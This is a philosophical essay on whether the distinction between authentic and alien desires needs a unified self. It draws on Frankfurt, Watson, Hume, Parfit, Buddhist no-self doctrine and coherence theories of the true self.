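# Whether a unified self is needed to distinguish authentic from alien desires

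## What it means to call a desire one's own or alien

A person's desire is authentic, or her own, if it reflects what she herself wants, and alien if it merely occurs in her. People rely on this distinction in ordinary life, as when a smoker complains of a craving she would gladly lose, or when parents suspect that a cult has put a wish into their son's head. Philosophers also rely on it in theories of freedom, manipulation and what is good for a person.

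The contrast between one's own desires and alien ones seems to need a self, because a desire can't come from outside unless there is something for it to be outside of. But several Buddhist and Western accounts of the mind deny that any single persisting self exists. Whether the contrast still holds if they are right depends a good deal on what "my desire" and "a unified self" mean.

*Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* (Noggle 1995) illustrates the distinction with two cases. A psychologist kidnaps Jack and conditions him to feel a strong urge to bark like a dog whenever he sees someone in a necktie. The urge persists after he escapes. Jill lives in a culture where mourners wear ties and people customarily greet them by barking, so she wants to bark to show respect. Both desires can lead to barking at the same ties, but most people would call Jill's desire her own and Jack's alien. Noggle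 then imagines giving both of them a drug that removes the distress of an unsatisfied urge. Satisfying Jill's desire still seems to do her some good, but barking no longer seems to do Jack any. Noggle reports the common thought that Jack's urge arises from outside his self, but concedes that it is unclear what this means, if anything.

### Three meanings of "my desire"

In the weakest sense, a desire is mine if it occurs in me. Frankfurt (1976), in *Identification and externality*, granted that every event in the history of a person's mind is that person's, just as every movement of a human body is somebody's movement. He called this a "gross literal truth" and thought that it hid a distinction worth keeping. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, counts itches, pains, perceptions and decisions as a person's own in this broad sense, along with the unconscious desires and beliefs that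 best explain what someone does. Jack's urge to bark is therefore his own. The cause of a desire makes no difference, so even a desire that neuroscientists produce in a woman by stimulating her brain is hers.

Whether a desire feels like mine is a further question. Guillot (2016), in *I Me Mine*, distinguishes an experience's occurring in a subject, the subject's awareness of the experience, and her awareness of it as her own. She reserves the word "mineness" for the third, which seems to be missing in some psychiatric cases. Hirjak, Breyer and colleagues (2013), in *Disturbance of Intentionality*, describe the "made" impulses that some people with schizophrenia report, in which a powerful impulse to do something arises in the patient but feels as if it comes from an outside agent.

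Hirjak and colleagues use the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's distinction between a sense of ownership, the feeling that a body or limb belongs to oneself, and a sense of agency, the feeling that one is producing the action. They argue that in the phase before full psychosis, patients can keep a sense of ownership over their movements while their sense of agency weakens. One patient recalled having to think hard about every movement, even picking up a toothbrush.

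Theories of authenticity disagree about the last meaning, that a desire speaks for me, which does not follow from either of the others. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often have intrusive thoughts that they do not want and whose arrival they cannot control. According to the review *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, they still identify these thoughts as theirs. Similarly, a person may find a desire entirely familiar and still refuse to accept that it speaks for them.

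A desire can also be authentic and yet feel unfamiliar. Another of Noggle's characters, Hansel, is easily distracted at his job and wants to want to work. This second-order desire, a desire about his own desires, does not get him working on its own, so he successfully conditions himself to be motivated. Noggle expects most people to count the new motivation as authentic. Nothing in the story requires it to feel familiar at first, so Hansel might find his diligence strange and still be glad of it.

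It is natural to think that a desire "speaks for" a person when the person identifies with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) points out that identifying can mean two things. The first is acknowledging that the desire is part of oneself, which an addict can do even with the craving she most detests. The second is approving of the desire, which looks too strict as a test because people have plenty of traits that are plainly theirs but that they do not fully approve of. Most people would say that a vain man who wishes he were not vain is still vain. Theories that rely on endorsement, meaning a person's reflective approval of having a desire and acting on it, have to find a position between these two readings.

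Scanlon adds that the question of which desires "belong" to someone can express two different concerns. One is what a person can fairly be credited or criticized for, and the other is what makes a desire fully his own, part of who he is. His example is a neuroscientist who makes a man feel hatred for certain people. If the hatred lasts only a moment, we learn nothing about him from it, because anyone's brain would respond in the same way. But if she alters him so that he is always upset to see these people and angry when things go well for them, Scanlon thinks he has become morally worse, exactly as if bitter experience had changed him, even though on reflection he finds the feelings disreputable. Not everyone will agree. If Scanlon is right, though, people can be open to criticism for attitudes they disown, so whether someone can be blamed for a desire does not settle whether it is authentic,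 which is a matter of the second concern.

### Five meanings of "a unified self"

The phrase "unified self" is at least as loose. On the most demanding reading, it means a persisting self, a single thing that has a person's experiences and desires and stays the same throughout that person's life, as a soul would. This is much more than the subject present in any one experience, which Gallagher calls the "minimal self". *An evolutionary account of impairment of self in cognitive disorders* quotes a definition of the minimal self as "unextended in time". A life could include a minimal self at every waking moment without any single thing lasting through all of them.

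A second reading requires only psychological continuity, which Scanlon describes when he says what he takes himself to be. Sleep interrupts his stream of consciousness, but several things hold it together. His likes, dislikes and beliefs stay fairly constant. His states refer to one another, as when he remembers a past decision or carries out an earlier intention. The whole stream also presumably has a continuous causal basis, although he declines to say whether this matters to identity in its own right. His description includes no further thing that owns the stream, so it is compatible with reductionism about persons, the view that a person's existence consists only in a body and a series of connected physical and mental events.

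Unity can also mean coherence among a person's present desires, values and beliefs, regardless of her past. Frankfurt's ideal of wholeheartedness, in which a person has no unresolved conflict about which of her desires to stand behind, is a unity of this kind. Noggle's own explanation of Jack uses a related one. He says that a self is at least a believer, and that a believer's beliefs respond to one another, so someone who learns that a glass holds motor oil no longer wishes to drink from it. Conditioning can install a belief-like state that does not respond to the person's beliefs in this way. Jack is moved as if he believed that barking at ties wards off pain, though he does not believe this. On Noggle's account, the desire is alien because the isolated state behind it contradicts what Jack believes. This gives "outside the self" a definite meaning that does not depend on anything that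 lasts a lifetime.

Fourth, a person may have unity because her life makes a connected story. Her narrative identity is who she is according to the life story by which she makes sense of herself. The bioethicists Catriona Mackenzie and Mary Jean Walker apply this idea to treatments that alter the brain. *‘A Life of Our Own’* singles out a passage in which they ask whether the patient can afterwards resume the work of repairing an integrated story. Such a story can include reversals. If someone leaves a monastery and comes to despise everything he used to value, his new attitudes cohere little with his old ones, but he may be able to explain very well how he got from one to the other.

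Finally, there is practical unity, the unity of an agent who has to act. A person has only one body, so whatever her desires, she must eventually settle what *she* will do. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard uses the term "practical identities" for the points of view from which people reflect on what they value. One person has several, such as parent and citizen, and their demands can conflict.

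The Greek legend of Agamemnon, which Erinakis (2023) discusses in *Why authenticity precedes autonomy*, shows that a person can have some of these unities without others. Agamemnon must either sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia, so that the Greek army can sail for Troy, or keep her alive and lose the war. He is psychologically continuous with the man he was last year, and his life makes a story. But he lacks coherence, because he wants both to save his daughter and to win the war, and he cannot do both. He must still act as one agent. Erinakis thinks that both desires may be authentic, and that whichever one Agamemnon follows, he will follow it authentically but not wholeheartedly.

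Whether authenticity needs a unified self is therefore five questions, one for each kind of unity, and there is no reason to expect the same answer to all of them. Someone might hold that a desire is a person's own only if it fits her other present attitudes, and also accept the no-self view, on which there are only connected mental and bodily events and no persisting self. Someone else might require a continuous life story but care little about present coherence. One could also doubt that authenticity needs any of the five kinds of unity. Erinakis says that all existing theories of authenticity rely on some kind of self. He proposes one based on creativity that he says will not require "a substantial theory of the self", but leaves its details to later work.

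### Authenticity, autonomy and being the same person

Autonomy is self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia sorts the conditions philosophers have placed on it into two families. Competency conditions concern what a person is able to do: think rationally, control herself, and avoid systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions concern whether the desires she acts on are her own. On this common picture, authenticity is only one part of autonomy and does not guarantee the rest. The paper *Agency and Inner Freedom* discusses Jane, who wishes to stay sober but drinks. It considers the diagnosis that Jane lacks self-government because the true Jane, the one with the wish, is not sufficiently in charge of what the wider Jane does. Such a failure can be limited to one activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts addicted smokers who run the rest of their lives well as autonomous in general,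 though they lack control over their smoking.

Erinakis wants to separate authenticity further from autonomy. He imagines a woman who decided for herself to quit smoking a year ago, still judges that she should not smoke, and now wants a cigarette. He thinks that her desire may be authentic, and that if she smokes she is "authentically non-autonomous". In another of his cases, secret agents hypnotise a man to murder a prime minister and then confess that he did it for his own reasons. The man endorses his desire at every level of reflection he is capable of, but Erinakis denies that he ever authentically wanted to kill. A philosopher who makes endorsement the test will disagree that the ex-smoker's desire may be authentic, and may have to say that the assassin's is. This disagreement is about whether the desires are their own, which is a separate question from whether either person is in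 control.

Numerical identity, by contrast, is the relation that holds when two descriptions pick out one individual, as the child in an old photograph and the adult holding it are one person. On the ordinary view, the man who escapes from the psychologist is the man the psychologist kidnapped, which is part of why the urge to bark is a misfortune for Jack and not just a trait of some new person. Scanlon's remark that the altered man has become worse also assumes that he is the same man as before. A person can therefore remain numerically the same while acquiring alien desires. When relatives say of a patient that "she isn't herself any more", they normally mean that what she now wants no longer seems to be her own, not that she is literally someone else.

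### Four test desires

Theories of authenticity are easiest to compare by applying them to particular desires. Each of the four desires below occurs in the person's own mind, and three are externally induced, meaning that someone or something else mainly produced them. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes a desire alien.

The publisher's summary of *Alien experience* (2020), a philosophical book about estrangement from one's own states of mind, describes a smoker who is disgusted at still wanting to smoke even when thinking about dying while the children are young. The craving feels familiar enough, but the smoker rejects it.

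A man with no interest in gardening goes to bed. While he sleeps, someone alters his brain without his knowledge, and he wakes up wanting to garden. The desire fits his love of the outdoors, his patience, his free afternoons and everything else he wants, and when he thinks it over, he is pleased to have it.

A girl's school makes her learn the cello, and she resents it for two years. By thirty she loves chamber music and would not want to give it up. She knows that if she had gone to a different school, she would never have cared about it.

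**A desire shaped by a recommendation feed.** A man opens a video app to watch cooking clips. The software that selects his next video gradually adds clips about expensive wristwatches because he tends to keep watching them, and after a year he badly wants such a watch. Unlike the girl's teachers, who meant her to love music, nobody at the company that runs the app meant him to want a watch. He has never wondered where the desire came from.

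## The argument that without a self no desire is alien

People who call Jack's urge to bark alien usually explain that it came from outside him. If there is no self for it to be outside of, this explanation seems to fail, and the failure seems to spread to every other desire:

1. A desire is alien only if it comes from outside the self of the person who has it.
2. There is no self.
3. If there is no self, nothing is outside it.
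4. Therefore no desire is alien.

The argument is valid, because a desire can't be outside a self that doesn't exist. But by the same reasoning, if a desire is a person's own only when it comes from her self, and she has no self, then none of her desires are her own.

If there is no self, no desire is alien, but none is authentic either. People can easily notice only the half that suits them. A cult leader might say that he did his followers no wrong because they had no selves to violate. But he could not then use his usual defence, that their devotion is now really theirs.

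The argument's weak point is the word "self". The claim that there is no self is plausible only if "self" means a persisting self, so the first step must use the word in the same sense. But Noggle's explanation of why Jack's urge is alien doesn't require a persisting self, so anyone who accepts that explanation will reject the first step.

A more careful version avoids this problem:

1. The word "alien" marks a real difference between desires only if something other than our habits of classification fixes a boundary around the person.
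2. Only a persisting self could fix such a boundary.
3. There is no persisting self.
4. Therefore "alien" marks no real difference between desires.

The argument for the second step is that causes connect the events in one person to events in others. If a person is only a great many connected events, then the cellist's love of music has some causes in her and others in her teachers. We can draw a line around some of these events, but we could have drawn other lines, and nothing about the events themselves seems to make one line better than another. No desire would then be one's own either, since "one's own" and "alien" refer to opposite sides of the same boundary.

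This version of the argument lets people go on calling desires alien, but it casts doubt on whether they are stating a fact when they do. How worrying that is depends on what remains if there is no self, and people who deny the self disagree about that.

### Hume, Dennett and Metzinger

David Hume gave the best-known Western denial of a unified self in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), in the section on personal identity. He reported that whenever he looked into himself, he found some particular perception, such as heat, pain, love or hatred, and that he never caught himself without one. He concluded that people are "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions". He used "perception" for anything present to the mind, including desires.

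Hume denied that there is a simple, unchanging thing that has the perceptions. He accepted that there are perceptions, and that they resemble and cause one another. He compared the mind to a republic, which remains the same republic while its members and laws change, because each generation gives rise to the next.

The bundle theory gives "outside" one clear meaning, since a perception is outside my bundle if it is in yours. This doesn't help with Jack, whose urge to bark is in his own bundle along with everything else he thinks and feels. Being in the bundle makes a desire his only in the weakest sense. Hume's comparison with a republic is more promising, because a republic can have residents who are not citizens. Its laws determine which residents are citizens, so the question becomes what in a mind could determine which of its desires are authentic. Hume didn't say, and in an appendix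 published the following year he admitted that he could not even explain what unites the perceptions in one mind.

Daniel Dennett, in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992), compared the self to an object's centre of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is not a special particle in the chair, and a hoop's is in empty air, but we can use the idea to predict when the chair will tip over. Dennett thought that a self is a similar abstraction, the central character in the stories that a person and others tell about that person. He denied that the brain contains some further thing that is the self, but he accepted that there is a body, its behaviour and a story that fits the behaviour well or badly.

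On this view, a desire might be alien if it doesn't fit the story a person tells about himself. But such stories leave many things open. The man who wants a wristwatch has never told himself anything about where the desire came from or what it means to him, so there may be no answer to whether it is authentically his.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind, claimed in *Being No One* (2003) that nobody has ever been or had a self. In his view, there is only a self-model, a representation that the brain constructs of the whole organism. The organism can't recognize the model as a model, so it seems to itself to be in direct contact with a self. A limb or a thought feels like mine when the brain has integrated it into the model. Metzinger can therefore describe the "made" impulses of schizophrenia without supposing that they lie outside a real self. The patient's brain produces the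 impulse but fails to integrate it into the model.

This looks like a counterexample to the claim that only a persisting self could fix a boundary, because whether a brain has integrated an impulse into its self-model doesn't depend on how anyone chooses to classify impulses. But the boundary is in the wrong place. It separates impulses that feel like one's own from those that don't, so the smoker's craving, which feels entirely familiar, would count as the smoker's own.

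### The five aggregates and two kinds of truth

Buddhist philosophers denied the self many centuries before Hume. According to Panaïoti's *Illusion or Delusion* (2021), all Buddhist schools reject a self that is a simple, bounded, enduring entity, and hold that nearly everyone believes in one, at least implicitly. In place of the self, early Buddhists described five groups of elements, or aggregates: form (the body), feeling (the pleasant, painful or neutral tone of an experience), perception, volitions and consciousness. Volitions include desires, intentions and mental habits.

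The Abhidharma, a later tradition of systematic Buddhist analysis, broke the aggregates down further. Das (2023), in *Vasubandhu on the First Person*, explains the version that the Indian philosopher Vasubandhu gave in the fourth or fifth century CE. In his account, the basic constituents of the world are dharmas, momentary qualities and events such as heat or a single pain. Vasubandhu counts a thing as basic if we can still be aware of it after taking it apart, physically or in thought. A pot fails this test because once it is broken, there is no longer a pot to be aware of. Water fails because if we subtract its visible form and liquidity in thought, nothing remains that we could think of as water. A person also fails, because a person is a causally connected stream of dharmas.

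Things that fail this test can still exist conventionally, meaning it is useful for us to accept them. Vasubandhu insisted that someone who says "the pot exists" speaks the truth. Das reads this as a conventional truth, which mentions things that are not basic but indirectly tracks how the basic things are. An ultimate truth mentions only what is basic.

Vasubandhu applied this to persons in a debate with the Vātsīputrīyas, Buddhists who held that the individual is more than a name. In Stcherbatsky's (1919) translation, *The Soul theory of the Buddhists*, he compares the individual to milk, which is nothing more than a certain colour, smell and taste. He accepts the word "individual" if it is likewise a name for the elements of a life. His opponents reply that a person depends on the elements as fire depends on fuel, and is neither the same as them nor different. Vasubandhu presses them to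 explain this dependence and rejects all their answers.

The original argument switches from ultimate to conventional truth when it starts from the ultimate truth that there is no self and concludes that Jack has nothing to complain of. Ultimately, there is also no Jack, no psychologist and no necktie. It is ultimately true that no desire is alien, but it is also ultimately true that nobody has ever owned a cart. Conventionally, Jack exists and has desires, and Vasubandhu allows us to call his stream of aggregates a self.

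This shows only that Vasubandhu's denial of an ultimate self doesn't rule out the distinction between authentic and alien desires. The distinction might still be a bad convention, like the belief in witches, which many people once found useful.

### The discourse on not-self

The Buddha argued from lack of control in a discourse that tradition counts as his second sermon (Saṃyutta Nikāya 22.59). In Bhikkhu Sujato's translation, Reading Faithfully's *Anattalakkhaṇasutta*, he tells five followers that if form were self, it would not lead to affliction, and they could command it: "May my form be like this!" But bodies fall ill whatever anyone wishes, so form is not self. He repeats the reasoning for feeling, perception, volitions and consciousness. He also argues that each of these five aggregates is impermanent, and what is impermanent is suffering, so it makes no sense to regard any of them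 as "mine".

The step about volitions matters most for desires. Adam (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom*, reads the Buddha as denying that people can directly choose what to want, including the desires and values they identify with, but not that they can do what they want. The smoker can't wish the craving away, which is a large part of why it seems alien. But the smoker can't wish away the desire to quit either, and the cellist can't wish away her love of chamber music. If lack of control were enough to make the craving alien, it would make these desires alien too.

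The discourse therefore supports the conclusion that no desire is one's own more directly than the conclusion that none is alien. In Ñanamoli Thera's translation of the *Anatta-lakkhana Sutta* on Access to Insight, the follower who understands this "finds estrangement in determinations", where "determinations" is Ñanamoli's word for volitions. A related discourse on Dhamma.gift teaches that since the aggregates don't belong to a self, one should give up desire for them. The follower comes to see all desires somewhat as the smoker sees the craving.

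But the standard of ownership is extremely demanding, since a desire counts as mine only if it obeys me directly and never leads to affliction. People's native languages don't obey them directly, and we still call those languages theirs. Adam says that the argument relies on a conceptual link between self and control. He also identifies an unstated assumption that the five aggregates are all there is to a person. Without that assumption, the self might be something other than the aggregates.

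A defender of authentic desires can agree that there is no inner controller and add that calling a desire "mine" never meant it was under my direct command. Hansel's motivation to work seems to be his own, though he had to condition himself to get it. The Buddha does not deny this kind of indirect influence. Adam observes that the Buddha's teaching assumes people can do something about their suffering, though not simply by wishing.

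One detail of the text counts against the claim that without a self there is no outside. The Buddha tells his followers to say "this is not mine" of every aggregate, whether "internal or external", and the Pali repeats this pair for volitions. Ñanamoli translates the pair as "in oneself or external". The external volitions are most likely other people's, but even if they are not, the Buddha distinguishes inside from outside in the same sentence in which he denies ownership of both.

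### Parfit's divided patient

Derek Parfit, the British philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) made reductionism a central topic in the West, thought that "Buddha would have agreed" with him (quoted in Coseru 2020, *Reasons and Conscious Persons*). Parfit denied that a person is a soul or anything else that exists separately from a brain, a body and experiences. He also rejected the subtler view that, even without such a separate thing, personal identity is a further fact beyond any continuity of body and mind.

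Parfit kept only a set of relations between the stages of a life. Two stages are psychologically connected when there are direct links between them, such as memories and intentions. They are psychologically continuous when overlapping chains of strong connectedness join them. A woman of fifty may have few direct links to the girl she was at ten, but overlapping chains still connect the two. Parfit called connectedness and continuity together relation R.

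In a case that he named My Division, a surgeon transplants the two halves of a patient's brain into two bodies just like the original. Two people wake up, and each is psychologically just like the patient. Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism*, goes through the possible answers to the question of what happened to the patient:

- The patient died. This is hard to believe, because people can survive the loss of half their brain, and here both halves live on.
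- The patient is one of the two. But nothing favours either of them.
- The patient is both. But two people can't be one person.

Parfit concluded that the question is empty. When a chess club splits into a Tuesday club and a Wednesday club, someone who knows who meets when already knows all there is to know about whether the old club survived. The same is true of the patient. Parfit also concluded that identity isn't what matters, since what happens to the patient is about as good as ordinary survival.

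He used the case to discuss survival, but it also bears on authenticity. Suppose the patient is the smoker, who decided the day before to quit. Both people wake up wanting to quit, and neither is the person who made the decision. It would be strange to call their desire alien for that reason. It fits their memories of previous attempts and their fear of dying while the children are young, and it came from the thinking that went into the decision.

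If this is right, a desire can pass to someone who is not strictly the same person and still be authentic. Someone who believes in souls could reply that the smoker's soul went into one of the two bodies, and that the desire is authentic only in that body. But then neither person could find out whether their wish to quit was authentic, which makes it hard to see why they should care whether it was.

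### Johnston's objections and a Buddhist reply

Mark Johnston attacked Parfit's claim that identity doesn't matter. He took Parfit to rely on the principle that if one fact consists in others, only those others can matter. If all facts consist in facts about particles, and particles don't matter in themselves, this principle implies that nothing matters. Johnston concluded that the principle is false. A painting can have a value that its paint and canvas lack, and a person's identity can matter even if the facts that make it up do not. A defender of authenticity could likewise say that a desire's being one's own can matter even if the facts that make it one's own do not.

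Parfit responded by restricting the principle to cases where the higher-level fact only redescribes the lower-level ones. If you know there is a small group of trees on a hill, you learn nothing new when told there is a copse there. He thought that facts about identity redescribe facts about continuity in this way, but that facts about people don't redescribe facts about particles. Johnston answered that we can't establish reductionism just by reflecting on our concepts. Parfit himself had said that strong evidence of reincarnation would support the opposite view. Hidalgo thinks Johnston has the better argument.

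He argues that a Buddhist reductionist can do better. He relies on Mark Siderits's interpretation of the Buddhist texts, which other scholars dispute. Parfit held that persons exist and consist in other things, whereas Siderits's Buddhist holds that nothing composite ultimately exists and that persons are useful fictions. One argument for this view is that a whole can't be identical to its parts, because it is one thing and they are many. It can't be distinct from them either, because it seems to get all its properties from them, so there would be no need to suppose that it exists. If that is right, ultimately no fact consists in other facts, so the principle that Johnston attacks doesn't apply to anything.

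Johnston could instead argue that dharmas are as worthless as particles. Hidalgo replies that some dharmas are pains and pleasures, and that these matter in themselves if anything does.

This reply has a serious drawback. We have no need to suppose that tables exist, but it doesn't obviously follow that they don't. Hidalgo claims only that Buddhist reductionism handles Johnston's objections better than Parfit's version does, not that it is better all things considered.

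The argument also implies that whether a desire is one's own could not matter in itself. The distinction might still be useful, because in Hidalgo's account we should choose between conventions by their results. The germ theory of disease and the old theory of imbalanced humours are both about composite things, so neither is ultimately true, but doctors who accept the germ theory cure more people. Similarly, the convention that Jack's urge is not really his might be justified because it directs help to Jack and blame to the psychologist. But if the man with the implanted desire enjoys his gardening and nobody is worse off, the argument implies that he has lost nothing that ultimately counts, which many people will find hard to accept.

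Johnston also defended a view he called minimalism, on which our practices don't depend on the metaphysical pictures we associate with them. If he was right, nothing we could discover about the self would show that no desire is alien, because people who disown a craving were never relying on a theory of the self. Hidalgo agrees that we can justify saving for retirement by its good results, whatever persons turn out to be. But he denies that reductionism, if true, should leave all our attitudes as they are. His example is the fear of death. Parfit thought death seems less bad once we see it as only the end of certain connections between experiences.

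Authenticity may be a similar mixed case. Someone who no longer believes in a self that owns her desires might give up looking for the desires she had before anyone influenced her, but still have good reason to want to be rid of a craving.

### What an alien desire is outside of

A thing can have an outside without having a self, because all it needs is a boundary. If a factory discharges dye into a river, the dye comes from outside the river, even though the river is only water moving along a bed. People who deny the self usually still accept at least three boundaries: those of the body, the causal stream and the set of a person's attitudes.

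The body is the simplest of these and the least useful. All four test desires occur inside the body, so by that measure none is alien. Judging desires by where their causes are doesn't help either, because nearly every desire, including the cellist's love of music, has some causes outside the body.

We can use the causal stream to ask whether a desire grew out of the person's earlier beliefs, memories and desires. The sleeping man's desire to garden did not, but the cellist's love of music did, with a good deal of pushing from her school. The desire for a watch did too, since the feed responded to what the man kept watching.

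The boundaries of the stream are vague. Parfit imagined a surgeon who gradually replaces someone's cells with those of the film star Greta Garbo, until the person who wakes up has Garbo's body, memories and character. After the first few cells, one of Garbo's tastes would be alien to the patient. At the end, the taste belongs to the person in the bed if anything does. Halfway through, Parfit thought, there is no answer to whether that person is the patient, so there may be no answer to whether the taste came from outside. Hidalgo compares this to the border between the Atlantic and the Pacific, which has no exact location, though most ships are plainly in one ocean or the other.

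But the stream can't explain the smoker's case, because the craving developed within it over many years. To count the craving as outside, we need to draw a boundary around some of the smoker's attitudes, such as the fear of dying and the wish to quit, and it is hard to say why those attitudes belong inside it. Adam objects that Frankfurt's account leaves it unclear which of a person's various "selves" is the true one, because people's second-order desires change and sometimes conflict.

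The philosopher Miri Albahari's interpretation of Buddhism raises a related problem. Panaïoti reports that she takes Buddhists to be saying that the apparently bounded self results from our identifying with various mental and physical states. If so, when the smoker identifies with the wish to quit, this helps to draw the self's boundary rather than revealing which side of an existing boundary the wish was on.

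Someone who accepts the more careful argument could grant all this and reply that we still choose among the boundaries. We do, but once we have chosen one, the facts settle most cases. Whether the desire to garden grew out of the man's earlier attitudes depends on what happened to him, not on how we like to classify desires. So something other than a persisting self can fix a boundary.

A persisting self wouldn't distinguish authentic desires from alien ones, because it would have all of a person's desires, including the smoker's craving and Jack's urge to bark. Someone who believes in souls could say that only some desires come from the soul's own nature, but would then need a way to tell which ones do. Any test they proposed, such as whether a desire fits the person's values, might work just as well if there were no soul.

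This leaves several options. One is to reject the no-self view, though that alone won't show which desires are authentic. Another is to accept that there is no real difference between authentic and alien desires, perhaps because no available way of drawing the distinction seems important enough. Those who want to keep the distinction can draw it according to how well a desire fits the person's other attitudes, how the desire arose, or the unity a person needs to act over time, which is the basis of Korsgaard's reply to Parfit. Or we could replace the distinction with questions about whether a desire does good and whether the person sees it clearly, and draw on Buddhist accounts of self-control such as the one Cummiskey's *Ego-less Agency* offers in place of Kantian autonomy.

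## The view that one's own desires are those that fit together

Philosophers who give a structural account of authenticity think a desire is a person's own if it fits her other attitudes in the right way. On this view, if the smoker's craving is alien, it is because it does not fit some group of her other attitudes. These philosophers disagree about which attitudes matter and what fitting them involves.

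### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt gave the best-known answer in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), where he compared three drug addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. The willing addict is glad to be addicted. If his craving faded, he would do whatever it took to get it back, according to the summary *Frankfurt's Theory*. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on.

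The difference lies in what Frankfurt called second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular desire should move one to act. Some second-order desires are not volitions. Frankfurt imagined a psychotherapist who wants to feel a craving for a drug to help him understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to move him to take the drug.

The unwilling addict has a volition against his craving, so when he takes the drug he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The willing addict has a volition in favour of his craving, which makes the craving his own. Neither could stop if he tried, so on this account a desire can be authentic even if the person has no control over it.

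### Watson's objection and the regress

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order desire is only one more desire. Adding it to the unwilling addict's conflict doesn't explain why this desire is his own and the craving isn't. Frankfurt could reply that the addict has a third-order desire to be guided by his second-order desire, but the same question applies to the third-order desire. The series either goes on forever or stops at a desire that the addict may care about no more than the wanton cares about his cravings.

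Watson instead distinguished valuing something from desiring it. A woman has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, but neither sees any value in doing so. The same can be true of lasting desires. Someone who thinks his sexual inclinations are the devil's work sees no reason to act on them, whereas a man who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life may admit that he is giving up something good. For Watson, what people most want, in the sense that matters for freedom, is what they most value. Since people mostly value activities and outcomes rather than their own desires, his account needs no hierarchy of desires.

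Frankfurt's first reply to the regress, in 1971, was that when a person commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises. This could just be a refusal to answer the question. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) he compared the decision to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures can keep checking the result, but it isn't arbitrary for him to stop once he is confident that he would keep getting the same answer. Similarly, a smoker who has thought hard about smoking can stop reflecting when she no longer expects to change her mind.

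But people can have doubts about their decisions too. Frankfurt's final answer, in *The Faintest Passion* (1992), was that a person identifies with a desire when she has a higher-order desire that endorses it and she is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Being satisfied means having no tendency to change how things stand. This is not a further attitude that needs its own endorsement, so the regress stops. An exhausted or depressed person might also have no tendency to change anything, so Frankfurt added that satisfaction requires this lack of restlessness to come from the person's understanding of her own state of mind.

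This probably stops the regress, but it leaves open Watson's question of why these attitudes should represent the person's own point of view. *Authenticity, Identity, and Fidelity to Self* (Kristinsson 2007) describes a thoroughgoing conformist who wants above all to resemble his idols. One film makes him laugh and cry, and gives him a new perspective on something he cares about. Another leaves him cold. He is sure that his idols would have the opposite reactions, so he hates his desire to see more films like the first and wholeheartedly tries to enjoy films like the second. On Frankfurt's account, he identifies with the desire he is acting on, but his behaviour seems clearly inauthentic.

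Frankfurt could reply that the conformist really wants to be like his idols, and that only his laughter is fake. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why we should count his love of the first film as alien.

Kristinsson describes a more troubling case, which is also a problem for Watson's view. A gay teenager grows up among people who condemn homosexuality, and he sincerely comes to believe that it is evil. The more he reflects, the surer he becomes that his attractions are "not really him". Both his second-order volitions and his values oppose his attractions, yet it would be strange to say that he is true to himself when he forces himself to date girls.

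### The whole self

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder avoid this result by denying that reflection has any special authority. In *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999), they discuss Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he ought to turn him in. Huck thinks he has been weak. If his considered judgement represents him, then his kindness to Jim is a lapse for which he deserves no credit, but most readers admire him for it.

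Arpaly and Schroeder argue that a person deserves more credit or blame for an action when the attitudes behind it are better integrated into her whole personality. Roughly, an attitude is well integrated if it deeply influences how she thinks, feels and behaves, and doesn't conflict with equally deep attitudes. Both a belief she reaches by careful reflection and a sympathy she has never thought about may be deep.

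They proposed this as an account of praise and blame, but we can extend it to authenticity: the better integrated a desire is, the more it is the person's own. There is then a strong case that the teenager's attraction to boys is his, because it affects his fantasies, his moods and what he finds satisfying. His belief that homosexuality is evil is deep too, and the conflict between them makes each less fully his own. This seems closer to the truth than saying that only the belief is his.

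In *Alienation and Externality* (1999), Arpaly and Schroeder also suggest why Frankfurt's view seems attractive. They think our judgements about which desires are external mostly follow a feeling of alienation, not the structure of the person's will. The unwilling addict feels alienated from his craving, but the teenager also feels alienated from his attractions, which suggests that the feeling is not a reliable guide to which desires are external.

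### Coherent values and rational beliefs

Reasons play a larger role in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu 2017), which identifies a person's true self with those of her values and rational beliefs that cohere. Roughly, they cohere if they are compatible with one another. On this view, to value something is to believe that it is good, in the sense that one has reason to pursue it. When two of a person's desires conflict, she has to decide which would be more valuable to fulfil, given the rest of what she values and believes. The preference she arrives at can become part of her true self.

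This view draws on the philosopher Laura Ekstrom, who gave three reasons for identifying the true self with attitudes that cohere. These attitudes tend to last, because the person has reasons for them. She can defend them against challenges, because she can appeal to her other attitudes. For the same reason, she feels comfortable owning them.

Pugh and colleagues compare their account with coherentism about knowledge, the view that beliefs are justified by how they support one another and not by a foundation of basic beliefs. Similarly, a person's values support one another, and no basic or essential self has to support the rest. This avoids Watson's regress, because no value needs a higher-order desire to support it.

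Critics of coherentism often object that a set of beliefs can be coherent and entirely false. A similar worry is that a person's values can be coherent without really being her own. The bioethicists Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill think we can assess authenticity at a single time, whatever the person was like before. Pugh and colleagues object that we could then check her present values only against themselves. They add a historical condition that her values must have developed through changes she could understand in terms of the values she already had.

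Their example is Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* who becomes generous after ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised. This persuades him only because he already dreads such a death, so his generosity can be authentic although it is new. A person could authentically replace all her values over time, but not all at once, just as sailors could replace every plank of a raft only while standing on the others.

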